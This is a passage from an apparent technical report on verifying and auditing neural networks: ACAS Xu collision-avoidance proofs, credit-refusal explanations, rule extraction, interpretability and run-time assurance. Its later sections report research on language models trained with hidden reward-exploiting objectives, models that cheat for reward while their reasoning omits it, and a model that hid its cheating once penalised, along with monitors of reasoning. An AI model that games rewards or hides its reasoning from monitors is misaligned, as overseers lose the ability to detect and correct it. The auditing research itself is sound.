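- A collision counts only if the aircraft are too close at one of the system's once-a-second updates.

A proof under these conditions would have been only a first step towards showing that the system is safe, but a collision would be strong evidence against the networks, because neither the pilot nor the sensors could have caused it.

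The networks accept continuous numbers, so nobody can try every input. Bak and Tran therefore added a step that rounds the state before it reaches the network, at first to 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. The simulated aircraft still move exactly, and only the network's inputs are coarse. A program can then find out what the network does by running it on each rounded state, whatever its size or design. The search has five steps:

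1. Divide all collision states into small sets, 1,267,200 of them at the initial rounding.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory in force.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and discard any for which they give a different advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, in which case the collision cannot happen, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin. The second outcome is a complete path to a collision.
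5. Replay that path on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, halve one of the rounding steps and search again.

The search usually found a collision in the original networks in less than a minute.

### A collision caused by the advice

In one of these encounters, both aircraft fly at the same altitude, the controlled aircraft at 114 feet per second (68 knots) and the intruder at 1,100 feet per second (652 knots). The intruder starts behind and slightly to the left, on a course that crosses behind the controlled aircraft and passes it on the right. If both flew straight, they would miss each other by about 4,260 feet.

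| Second | Distance (ft) | Advisory | Right turn so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | Clear | 0° |
| 7 | 54,540 | Weak right | 0° |
| 18 | 43,699 | Weak right | 16.5° |
| 54 | 7,604 | Strong right | 70.5° |
| 58 | 3,418 | Weak right | 82.5° |
| 60 | 1,299 | Strong right | 85.5° |
| 61 | 254 | Strong right | 88.5° |

For seven seconds the network correctly advises no turn. It then advises a right turn, towards the intruder's path. At second 18 the two aircraft are flying in almost the same direction, and if they flew straight from there, they would still stay about 2,650 feet apart. But the network keeps advising right turns until the slow aircraft crosses in front of the fast one.

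None of the ten properties forbids this turn. Property 6 requires "clear" for some distant intruders, but only for those flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. Simulation statistics could also hide the problem, because developers usually compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system that prevents many can score well even if it causes a few.

An intruder at 652 knots exceeds the 600-knot limit that Christensen and colleagues give for the operational system's standard. But another of Bak and Tran's collisions is well within that limit, with the controlled aircraft at 66 knots and the intruder at 231. The two aircraft start on a collision course. The network waits 55 seconds, then advises a weak left turn for 86 seconds. As the intruder passes directly behind, its bearing changes from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers mean the same direction, but the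 network switches to "strong right", and the aircraft come within 471 feet of each other. Bak and Tran think the jump in the input probably caused the collision. For similar errors in their own networks, Christensen and colleagues suggest supplying the sine and cosine of each angle, because these do not jump.

Random simulation finds few of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, and each batch contained 17 collisions on average. In every collision, the intruder flew faster than 927 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one collision occurred in every 14 batches.

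### The conditions under which the proof succeeded

Most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the controlled aircraft restricted to speeds of 1,000–1,200 feet per second. The search ruled out every collision in that range, after 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. When they lowered the range to 950–1,000, they found another real collision, at 964 feet per second.

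The successful proof has narrow limits. Its speed range starts at 592 knots, so hardly any of it falls below the standard's 600-knot limit. The proof applies only to the networks with the rounding step in front of them, so a manufacturer would have to install that step too. It also covers positions only at whole seconds. Two aircraft that meet head-on at a combined 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so a near collision could begin and end between two checks. Bak and Tran say that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

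They also did not replay the collisions using the original look-up table, so their results don't show whether compression caused the dangerous advice or the networks learned it from the table.

### An earlier proof for simpler networks

Julian and Kochenderfer had already proved HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS safe over time. These systems are simplified, open-source imitations of early versions of ACAS Xu and of ACAS Xa, its counterpart for crewed aircraft. Their method divides the possible states into cells and uses a verifier to find every advisory the network might give in each one. Working forwards from all the starting cells, it finds which cells the aircraft could occupy a second later under any of those advisories. It repeats this step until it reaches a collision cell or the set of reachable cells stops changing. If the set stops changing and contains no collision cell, the system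 is safe for unlimited time.

| | HorizontalCAS proof | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, each with five layers of 25 nodes | 45, each with six layers of 50 nodes |
| Own speed (ft/s) | 200 | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (ft/s) | 185 | 0 to 1,200 |
| Maximum distance (ft) | 50,000 | 60,760 |
| How the method treats the network | Overestimates its possible advisories | Rounds its inputs |
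| What a failed proof means | A collision may or may not be possible | The method looks for a real collision by replay |

The two results are compatible because the HorizontalCAS networks avoid collisions at one pair of speeds, and the collisions that Bak and Tran found occur at others. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, they also found the larger networks safe, with rounding. Their proof took 61 seconds, compared with 227 hours of processor time for the HorizontalCAS proof. According to Bak and Tran, earlier work on the original networks, including *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), had covered only particular scenarios with small sets of starting states.

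The HorizontalCAS proof guarantees a separation of 1,046 feet, but only if the aircraft turn at exactly the assumed rates. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slightly different turn rates, they could no longer rule out a collision. They then trained new networks that tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second by alerting more often. The proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, and when the measured position could be wrong by 5% of the distance. With that much error, the network might keep switching between "strong left" and "strong right", like the invented network at the start of this section.

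The proof for VerticalCAS tolerated more variation. Against an intruder in level flight, it held if the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. It also failed if the pilot took three seconds to respond, because the aircraft could climb on old advice after the network had switched to "descend", pass through the intruder's altitude and trigger another reversal. Adding a conventional rule that blocked any second reversal made the proof succeed again.

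### Decision rules that guarantee the outcome

Some rules about single decisions do guarantee safety over time, if someone derives them from the physics. Suppose a car is closing on the vehicle ahead at v metres per second, the gap is p metres, and the car can brake at up to B metres per second squared. The vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed. The car can still avoid a collision if

```
p > v² / (2B)
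```

At a speed of v = 10 m/s and a braking deceleration of B = 5 m/s², the vehicle needs more than 10 metres of clear distance to stop safely. If it has enough distance to stop at the start, and every decision keeps this condition true until the next decision, the condition holds for a trip of any length. A verifier therefore has to check only single decisions, because the derivation extends the result to the whole trip.

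Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer turn this idea into a general method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). They start with a set of actions already proved safe for unlimited time and check that the network always chooses one of them. The conditions defining this set often contain squares and products, such as v², which most verifiers cannot handle, so their software splits each check into simpler ones. For networks that give vertical collision-avoidance advice, they proved safety without a time limit in some scenarios. In others, they found every region of inputs where the network chooses an action outside the safe set. A manufacturer could retrain the network on those regions or use a conventional fallback there.

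The result is only as reliable as the physical model. A network can also fail such a check without causing a collision, because it may recover later. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) also derived rules for single advisories from the motion of the aircraft, and found thousands of inputs on which their networks gave unsafe advice.

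### The old table as the specification

Another source of rules for single decisions is the logic that the network replaces. The ACAS Xu look-up table still exists, and an auditor can require the network to give the table's advisory in every listed state. A Safety Net enforces this requirement with a small store of corrections:

1. Check the trained network against the table.
2. Wherever they disagree, store the table's answer.
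3. In flight, consult the store first, and use the network only if the store has no entry for the current state.

A less accurate network needs a larger store, but the combined system still matches the table.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), by Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, introduced the design and checked whole regions of inputs. The full input space would have required nearly 37 billion regions, so the team considered only aircraft with no vertical separation, flying at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 regions. For each region, the team used verifiers to try to prove that the network could give only advisories that the table also gives somewhere in that region. Regions without a proof went into the store. The slower verifiers took two to three days.

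Christensen and colleagues report that the networks in the 2021 version agreed with the table 95–96% of the time and that the stored extracts took up at most 162 kilobytes. They also report 122 megabytes for one set of networks with 50 nodes per layer. That figure may be a mistake, because it is about 40 times the size of the 45 original networks, which have the same width.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published a new version in August 2026. It uses networks for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, and it checks every point on the state grid instead of checking regions. In the table, 1 MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.

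| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

After correction, agreement at these points is 100%. Christensen and colleagues at DLR list eleven EASA objectives that the method meets at least in part, and argue that it meets the most important ones by construction. One of these is the generalisation bound. They say the gap between performance in testing and in service is zero because the check has already covered every input on the grid. Two others require the trained and installed models to be verified against their requirements, and they argue that the same check does this.

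### How far the guarantee reaches

The argument is convincing for the grid, but real aircraft fly between the grid points. The DLR system rounds each state to the nearest point, whereas the original tables blend the scores of neighbouring points. Bearings on the horizontal grid are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift a bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 13,000 feet, that shifts the intruder's assumed position sideways by about 1,000 feet, twice the distance that defines a near collision. The system then gives the table's advice for a different encounter. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies only to the grid and leave the continuous case to future work.

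Bak and Tran point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large look-up table. Their backward search only needs to run the controller on each rounded state. Applying this search to a Safety Net could show whether the advice for rounded states still keeps the aircraft apart over a whole encounter.

The zero gap might not satisfy EASA's next set of objectives either. EASA's June 2026 draft splits the requirement for a bound into one before testing and one after. Christensen and colleagues argue that the check meets the second, but concede that the statistical bounds available for the first are still too loose for large networks. The check also assumes that the sensors put the aircraft at the right point on the grid.

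The memory savings are smaller than they first appear. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS X tables need, but their networks reproduce much smaller systems and learn only the winning advisory, not the scores. A plain list with one byte per grid point would hold the same information in 2.2 megabytes for the horizontal system and 36.5 for the vertical one, less than either Safety Net. More compact storage might reduce the vertical total to about 20 MiB, so the network could save some space there.

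The savings would have to come from the full systems, which are much larger. HorizontalCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second in the DLR version, while the standard covers 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full ACAS Xu has 1.2 billion states, about four orders of magnitude more than the 53,792 here. If the full system had 40 parts and the networks still agreed with the table 99.65% of the time, the store would hold about 170 million corrections. At 13 bytes per entry, the size the team proposes for a compact format, these would take up 2.2 gigabytes, more than four times the memory of the flight computer they cite. The team presents its results as a demonstration of the method, not as an estimate for a certified system.

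A Safety Net also reproduces any error in the table. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared an earlier version of ACAS X with conditions they had proved safe, and found cases where its advice conflicted with those conditions. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* builds a certification argument for the 2021 design and, according to Christensen and colleagues, takes the table as the formal specification. Someone therefore has to establish separately that the table is safe.

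### Policies without a reference

The method needs a reference that gives the right decision for every input and a set of inputs small enough to check. Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude network may meet both conditions, but Boeing's collision-avoidance network and most other policies trained on reward have no such reference.

Camera-based systems usually fail both conditions. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes an airborne object detector developed from a definition of the operating conditions, a dataset built to match it, and requirements for accuracy, memory and speed. None of these gives the correct answer for every possible picture. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists "specifiability", the difficulty of stating what such a system should do, among seven main challenges for certification. Even with a perfect reference,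 checking every input would be impossible. The simplified runway network described earlier receives only 128 greyscale pixels, but at 256 shades each they can form about 10^308 pictures.

Sometimes the old logic is still available, but the network is meant to differ from it. A lender may have a written scorecard that gives a decision for every applicant, but train a network on repayment records because the scorecard makes too many mistakes. A Safety Net built on the scorecard would undo every improvement. The auditor could still list the disagreements and ask the lender to justify them, but would need another standard to decide which decision was right.

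## Explanations and rules extracted from the model

Some rules concern the reasons for a decision, so passing every test or proving properties of the outputs cannot show that a lender has obeyed them. US law prohibits lenders from refusing credit because of race, sex or certain other characteristics, and since 1976 it has also required them to tell refused applicants why. People in the European Union have a comparable right under data protection law. EASA's guidance also calls for explanations, but credit regulators have had much longer to work out what counts as a reason.

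### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to give specific reasons for a decision against an applicant, including the principal ones. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason.

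The commentary was plainly written with scorecards in mind, where each factor earns a number of points. It accepts two ways of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. With invented numbers, the two methods can give different answers:

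| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Income | 20 | 22 | 28 |

The first method picks credit history (5 points short) and the second picks income (8 points short). Either notice would comply, so even a fully readable system can have more than one acceptable "principal reason". A neural network adds a further problem because it doesn't award points to separate factors.

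The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. The CFPB added in a note that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records. Lenders still have the duty, because the regulation and commentary apply to every kind of model, but they no longer have the agency's explicit statement of what it means for networks.

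Reasons also became more important in April 2026, when the CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results, and declared that the Act does not recognise such liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The ban on treating applicants differently because of race or sex remains. A federal regulator therefore can't rest a case on unequal approval rates alone, and has to show what led to the refusals. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement for one of the groups representing them.

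States can require more. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A bank can produce a list of data more easily than a list of reasons, since it only has to record the network's inputs.

### The "logic involved" in European law

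An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When CK asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the formula and the value assigned to her for each factor, along with a year of scores from the same calculation so that she could check the company's account.

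In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company must explain even a complex procedure, but handing over a formula or describing every step does not count as an explanation, because the recipient could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

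Neither legal system requires a readable model. The CJEU's suggestion suits a network rather well, because anyone who can run the network can raise the applicant's income step by step until the refusal becomes an approval. The resulting statement is true of the network whatever its weights are. But it describes only one applicant and one change, so it wouldn't reveal that the network sets a higher income threshold for women.

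### Dividing a refusal among its causes

To comply with Regulation B, a lender needs a ranking of the factors that counted against the applicant. Feature attribution produces one by giving each input a share of the decision. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a method for refusal notices that uses Shapley values. It compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant, switching the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the refused applicant's. A factor's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that factor switches, across all possible orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) tests the method on an invented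 applicant with four problems, using a score that rises with the risk of default.

Late payments add 3 to this applicant's score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4, but only if both are present. If the features are added one at a time, the short history adds 4 in the half of the possible orders where it comes after heavy use and nothing in the rest, so its average contribution, or Shapley value, is 2.

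| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

The method's main attraction is that the Shapley values add up to the whole difference between the two applicants, here 9.5 points. A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But if the lender refuses anyone more than 6 points above the reference, correcting the heavy use of credit would get this person the loan, because it would leave them 5.5 points above, while correcting the late payments would leave them 6.5 points above and still refused. If a credit bureau had misreported the heavy use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

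A worse problem for an auditor is that models with opposite rules can have identical explanations. Suppose instead that either fault alone triggered the 4-point penalty, and the second added nothing. Whichever fault was switched first would add 4, so both Shapley values would again be 2, but correcting only one fault would no longer reduce the penalty.

The explanation also depends on which reference applicant is used for comparison. A credit example in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) starts from the average applicant, whose score for "good credit" is 0.7, and divides up the drop to the refused applicant's 0.32. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate their method with a much stronger reference, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the approval threshold, because the notice is supposed to explain why the applicant fell short of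 approval. Their argument seems right, and the reference they propose matches the first of the two methods in the CFPB's commentary.

### Explanations that disagree or mislead

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed had run into conflicting explanations of a model in their daily work. Measures of how faithful each explanation is to the model also conflict, so they can't always resolve the disagreement.

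In the version of the example where either fault triggers the penalty, two measures disagree about which one-reason notice is better, "short history" or "late payments". Sufficiency, a common measure, keeps only the named factor and resets the rest to the reference. The short history alone preserves 4 points of the score and the late payments only 3, so "short history" ranks higher. Comprehensiveness resets only the named factor. Resetting the short history changes nothing, because the heavy use of credit still triggers the penalty, so "late payments" ranks higher. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these measures and a third can each rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that someone has to decide what a notice is for before anyone can measure its accuracy.

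A developer can also produce a misleading explanation on purpose, as Slack and colleagues showed in 2020. The popular tools SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and LIME (which fits a simple formula around one case) run the model on artificial applicants with altered or mixed values, many of whom look unlike any real person. The attack adds a detector that sends real applicants to a model that discriminates by race and artificial ones to a harmless model. Because the tools mostly test the harmless model, their explanations show race playing little part.

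*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack on models that decide using only a protected attribute. SHAP and LIME ranked irrelevant decoy inputs as the most important. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that such deception is possible even when the public can see every prediction, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and does not inspect the model.

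A detector can recognise an explanation tool's artificial queries and send them to a harmless model, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and reduced their emissions. Changing only the race on real applications is a cruder test, but it works better here because the altered records still look like real people, so the detector would probably send them to the discriminating model. This test misses a model that relies on postcodes instead of race, but attribution does little better, since it would only list "postcode" as a factor.

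### Fitting a readable tree to the policy

Attribution explains one decision at a time, while rule extraction is meant to describe the whole policy, usually by fitting a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision. The tree is a surrogate model, and its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same decision as the policy. Verifiers can check trees much more easily than networks, because each path through a tree is a list of conditions.

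Much of this work on reinforcement learning goes back to VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). A tree trained only on situations the network encounters does badly once its own mistakes lead it somewhere else. VIPER therefore lets the tree act. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, sets out the steps:

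1. Run the current policy (at first the network, afterwards the latest tree) and record the situations it reaches.
2. Ask the network what it would have done in each one, and add the answers to the training set.
3. Resample the set so that situations appear more often if the worst available action there would be very costly.
4. Fit a new tree, repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

The trees performed as well as the networks on three simple tasks: the video game Pong with positions supplied as numbers, a toy version of Pong, and balancing a pole on a cart. In the toy version, a solver found that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

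Later work has mostly tried to make the trees smaller. The tree for full Pong had 769 nodes, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can't follow a decision through a tree that deep, even though a computer can. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires. In 2025 Marton and colleagues trained trees directly on reward, with no network to imitate. Kohler and colleagues compared several kinds of small program extracted from networks and found that none was best across tasks and that simpler programs did not always perform worse. For ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues (2026) compressed the look-up tables into diagrams of yes-or-no tests without using a network.

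### What 99% fidelity can hide

Suppose a network controls a car's brakes, and an auditor extracts this tree from 100,000 recorded situations:

```
if anything is less than 20 m ahead:  brake
else:                                 keep speed
```

The network brakes for every vehicle but has never learned to brake for pedestrians.

| Situation | Cases | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing within 20 m | 59,000 | keeps speed | keeps speed |
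| Vehicle within 20 m | 40,000 | brakes | brakes |
| Pedestrian within 20 m | 1,000 | keeps speed | brakes |

The tree's fidelity is 99%. A verifier would prove in an instant that it always brakes for pedestrians, and the network never does.

Fidelity does give some protection when it is high enough. If the tree obeys the rule everywhere, the network can break it only where the two disagree, so

```
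violation rate where the rule applies  ≤  (1 − fidelity) / (share of cases where it applies)
```

If a rule governs 1% of cases, a tree with 99% fidelity to the network could disagree with it in all of those cases, and a tree with 99.99% fidelity could disagree in up to 1% of them. Comparing the tree and the network only in situations with pedestrians would give a tighter limit, but an auditor who has those situations and a precise rule can test the network directly, without a tree. VIPER gives more weight to situations where a bad action would lose more reward, but this doesn't guarantee agreement where the rule applies, because the reward may not reflect the rule.

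A surrogate is more useful for suggesting where to look for problems than for ruling them out. If a surrogate decision tree has a branch that refuses applicants under 25, the auditor can test whether the network refuses them too. The absence of such a branch is weak evidence that the network doesn't, particularly if the lender chose the tree. Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2019 that a developer can search for a surrogate that agrees closely with an unfair model but looks fair, which they called fairwashing.

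### Deploying the readable model

None of this matters if the tree makes the decisions, because any proof about the tree then covers the real system and the network was only a training aid. For this reason, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use readable models. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the black box, so every simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate. Many models often fit a dataset about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. When the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in 2018 to explain black-box models of loan repayment, Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that was nearly as accurate as the black boxes.

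The most serious reply is that a decision tree is readable only if its inputs are meaningful to people. A tree for credit files can test named quantities such as income, but one that tests whether pixel 40,212 is brighter than 0.3 is no more readable than a network. Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but a person still has to judge whether the network is measuring the similarity it appears to measure.

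Making a model readable also doesn't ensure that people will notice its mistakes. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see how a simple model of apartment prices worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. A readable model can still be unlawful, such as a scorecard that deducts points for an applicant's race, but an inspector would at least see the deduction.

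For credit decisions, Rudin's argument seems strong enough that a lender that wants to use a network should have to show how much accuracy a readable model would lose. Camera-based cars and language-model agents usually have no readable alternative of comparable ability, so an auditor has to work with the network.

### Studying the internal computation

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers use a network's weights and the activity of its nodes to work out what it computes. In the five-node network at the start, a reader can see that node A measures how far t exceeds 25, but in a language model a single node usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a list of thousands or millions. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, such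 as a city or a bug in code. To check whether a feature affects the output, researchers suppress or amplify it and see whether the output changes as expected. This test gives better evidence of what causes the output than a surrogate's resemblance to the policy does.

Auditing exercises have tested whether such methods find anything useful to an auditor. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a language model it had trained with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams investigated the model without being told the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data, so the result can't be credited to interpretability alone, but it does support giving auditors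 more than query access.

Automated auditors did less well on the same model. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that a single AI investigator identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many investigators raised this to 42%. AuditBench, a benchmark from early 2026, contains 56 models with hidden behaviours that they deny when asked. Its investigator did best with tools that only queried the model. Tools that read the internals sometimes helped, but some that worked well by themselves did not improve the investigation. In all these exercises someone had planted the behaviour, so the auditor's findings could be checked against a known answer. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether it has no hidden behaviour or the audit missed it.

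Much of what happens inside large models also remains unexplained. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers published diagrams that trace how features lead to an answer, and said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The diagrams describe a more readable replacement for the network. For one of the models studied, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time, which is very low fidelity by the standards of surrogate trees. Google DeepMind reported the same year that features from sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler method at recognising harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds.

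### From understanding to proof

Compact proofs can measure how complete an explanation of a network is. Researchers who understand how the network works should be able to prove something about its performance with less computation than running it on every input.

In 2024, Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof about small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Four numbers between 0 and 63 give about 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks had learned to attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attended to. In simplified form, a proof can therefore check that the larger number attracts enough extra attention in each of the 2,016 possible pairs, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate understanding gave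 better guarantees.

The proof is difficult because the explanation leaves out small effects in each part of the network that fit no pattern, and the proof has to assume that they all push towards a wrong answer at once. Bound propagation loses precision in a similar way when it treats related nodes separately. A 2025 study of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with only 14,400 inputs, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than checking every input. An auditor would check every input for a network that small. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model, and a guarantee of average accuracy would still permit the kind of failure that the braking example hides.

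### Whether stated reasoning reflects the cause

Unlike other networks, language models can produce an account of their reasoning in ordinary words. Many write out a chain of thought before they answer. An auditor could read it as a record of the decision, if it reflects what produced the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning includes what influenced its answer by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Anthropic also trained models in settings where they could earn reward by cheating. The models learned to cheat in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the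 settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Internal evidence also shows that a model's explanation can differ from how it computed the answer. One of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59 by estimating the total in one part of the network and working out the last digit in another. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Nothing suggests it was trying to deceive, since it had learned to add and had separately learned how people describe adding.

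Stated reasoning can still be useful evidence. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on programming tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind offer a plausible explanation for the difference. A model can act on a hint without writing anything down, but it needs written reasoning for a task too hard to do in one step, so that reasoning is more likely to show what it is doing. OpenAI found in December 2025 that models which reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Developers can destroy this evidence by penalising what a model writes. When OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. An auditor should therefore ask whether training ever rewarded or punished the contents of the reasoning. These percentages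 are for models from 2025 and may not hold for newer ones.

If a language-model agent refuses a loan and its notice gives "short credit history" as the reason, the auditor can test that reason by lengthening the history, leaving the rest of the application unchanged, and running the agent again several times, because its answers vary. If the agent keeps refusing and approves the loan only when the postcode changes, the notice did not give the principal reason, even if the agent's written reasoning looked sensible.

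## Checking each decision as the system runs

A manufacturer can use conventional software to check each of a learned policy's decisions before it takes effect and substitute a safe one where necessary, without having to explain the policy or prove it correct. An auditor can inspect this software by conventional methods. How much of the policy the auditor may then ignore depends on what the rule concerns and whether a safe substitute exists.

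### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this method run-time assurance. Control engineers proposed an early version in 1998, in which a simple, trusted controller stands by to take over from a more capable but less trusted one. The current standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), has the number F3269 and offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance during design. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe the draft of this edition, which they helped to write. In flight, the system works as follows:

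1. An input manager checks sensor data for consistency and passes on only what the trusted components may use.
2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's state, or the learned function's output, with a trigger threshold.
3. If the state or output crosses the threshold, a switch disconnects the learned function and connects a recovery function, which is trusted software that keeps the aircraft safe.
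4. Once the aircraft is back in its normal region, the switch may return control to the learned function.

Most of the engineering difficulty is in setting the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learned autopilot flies a drone at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area, and the recovery function can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Braking takes 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres. The drone travels another 10 metres if the monitor and switch take half a second, and its measured position may be wrong by 5 metres. The monitor must therefore trigger at least 65 metres from the edge. The return to the autopilot also needs a margin, because an autopilot still steering towards the edge would otherwise trigger the monitor again at once, and control would switch back and forth.

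The designer must also show that the monitor and recovery function cover every condition in which the learned function will operate. If a strong tailwind halved the drone's braking, the drone would need 115 metres to stop instead of 65. The designer would have to add a monitor that allows for wind, or forbid flights in such wind.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the trusted components need the assurance level that the learned function would otherwise need, so a DAL A function requires a DAL A monitor, switch and recovery function. In return, the manufacturer should be able to update the learned function after certification with few changes to the approval, which would remove much of the work involved in retraining a network.

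The method has been used in service, though mostly with conventional software. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations, gives the example of a system on military aircraft that warns the pilot of an imminent crash into the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond. NASA has also tested the method on small drones, in flights where the safety functions ran independently of an unassured autopilot and either the software or the pilot could start an emergency manoeuvre (Ancel, 2024).

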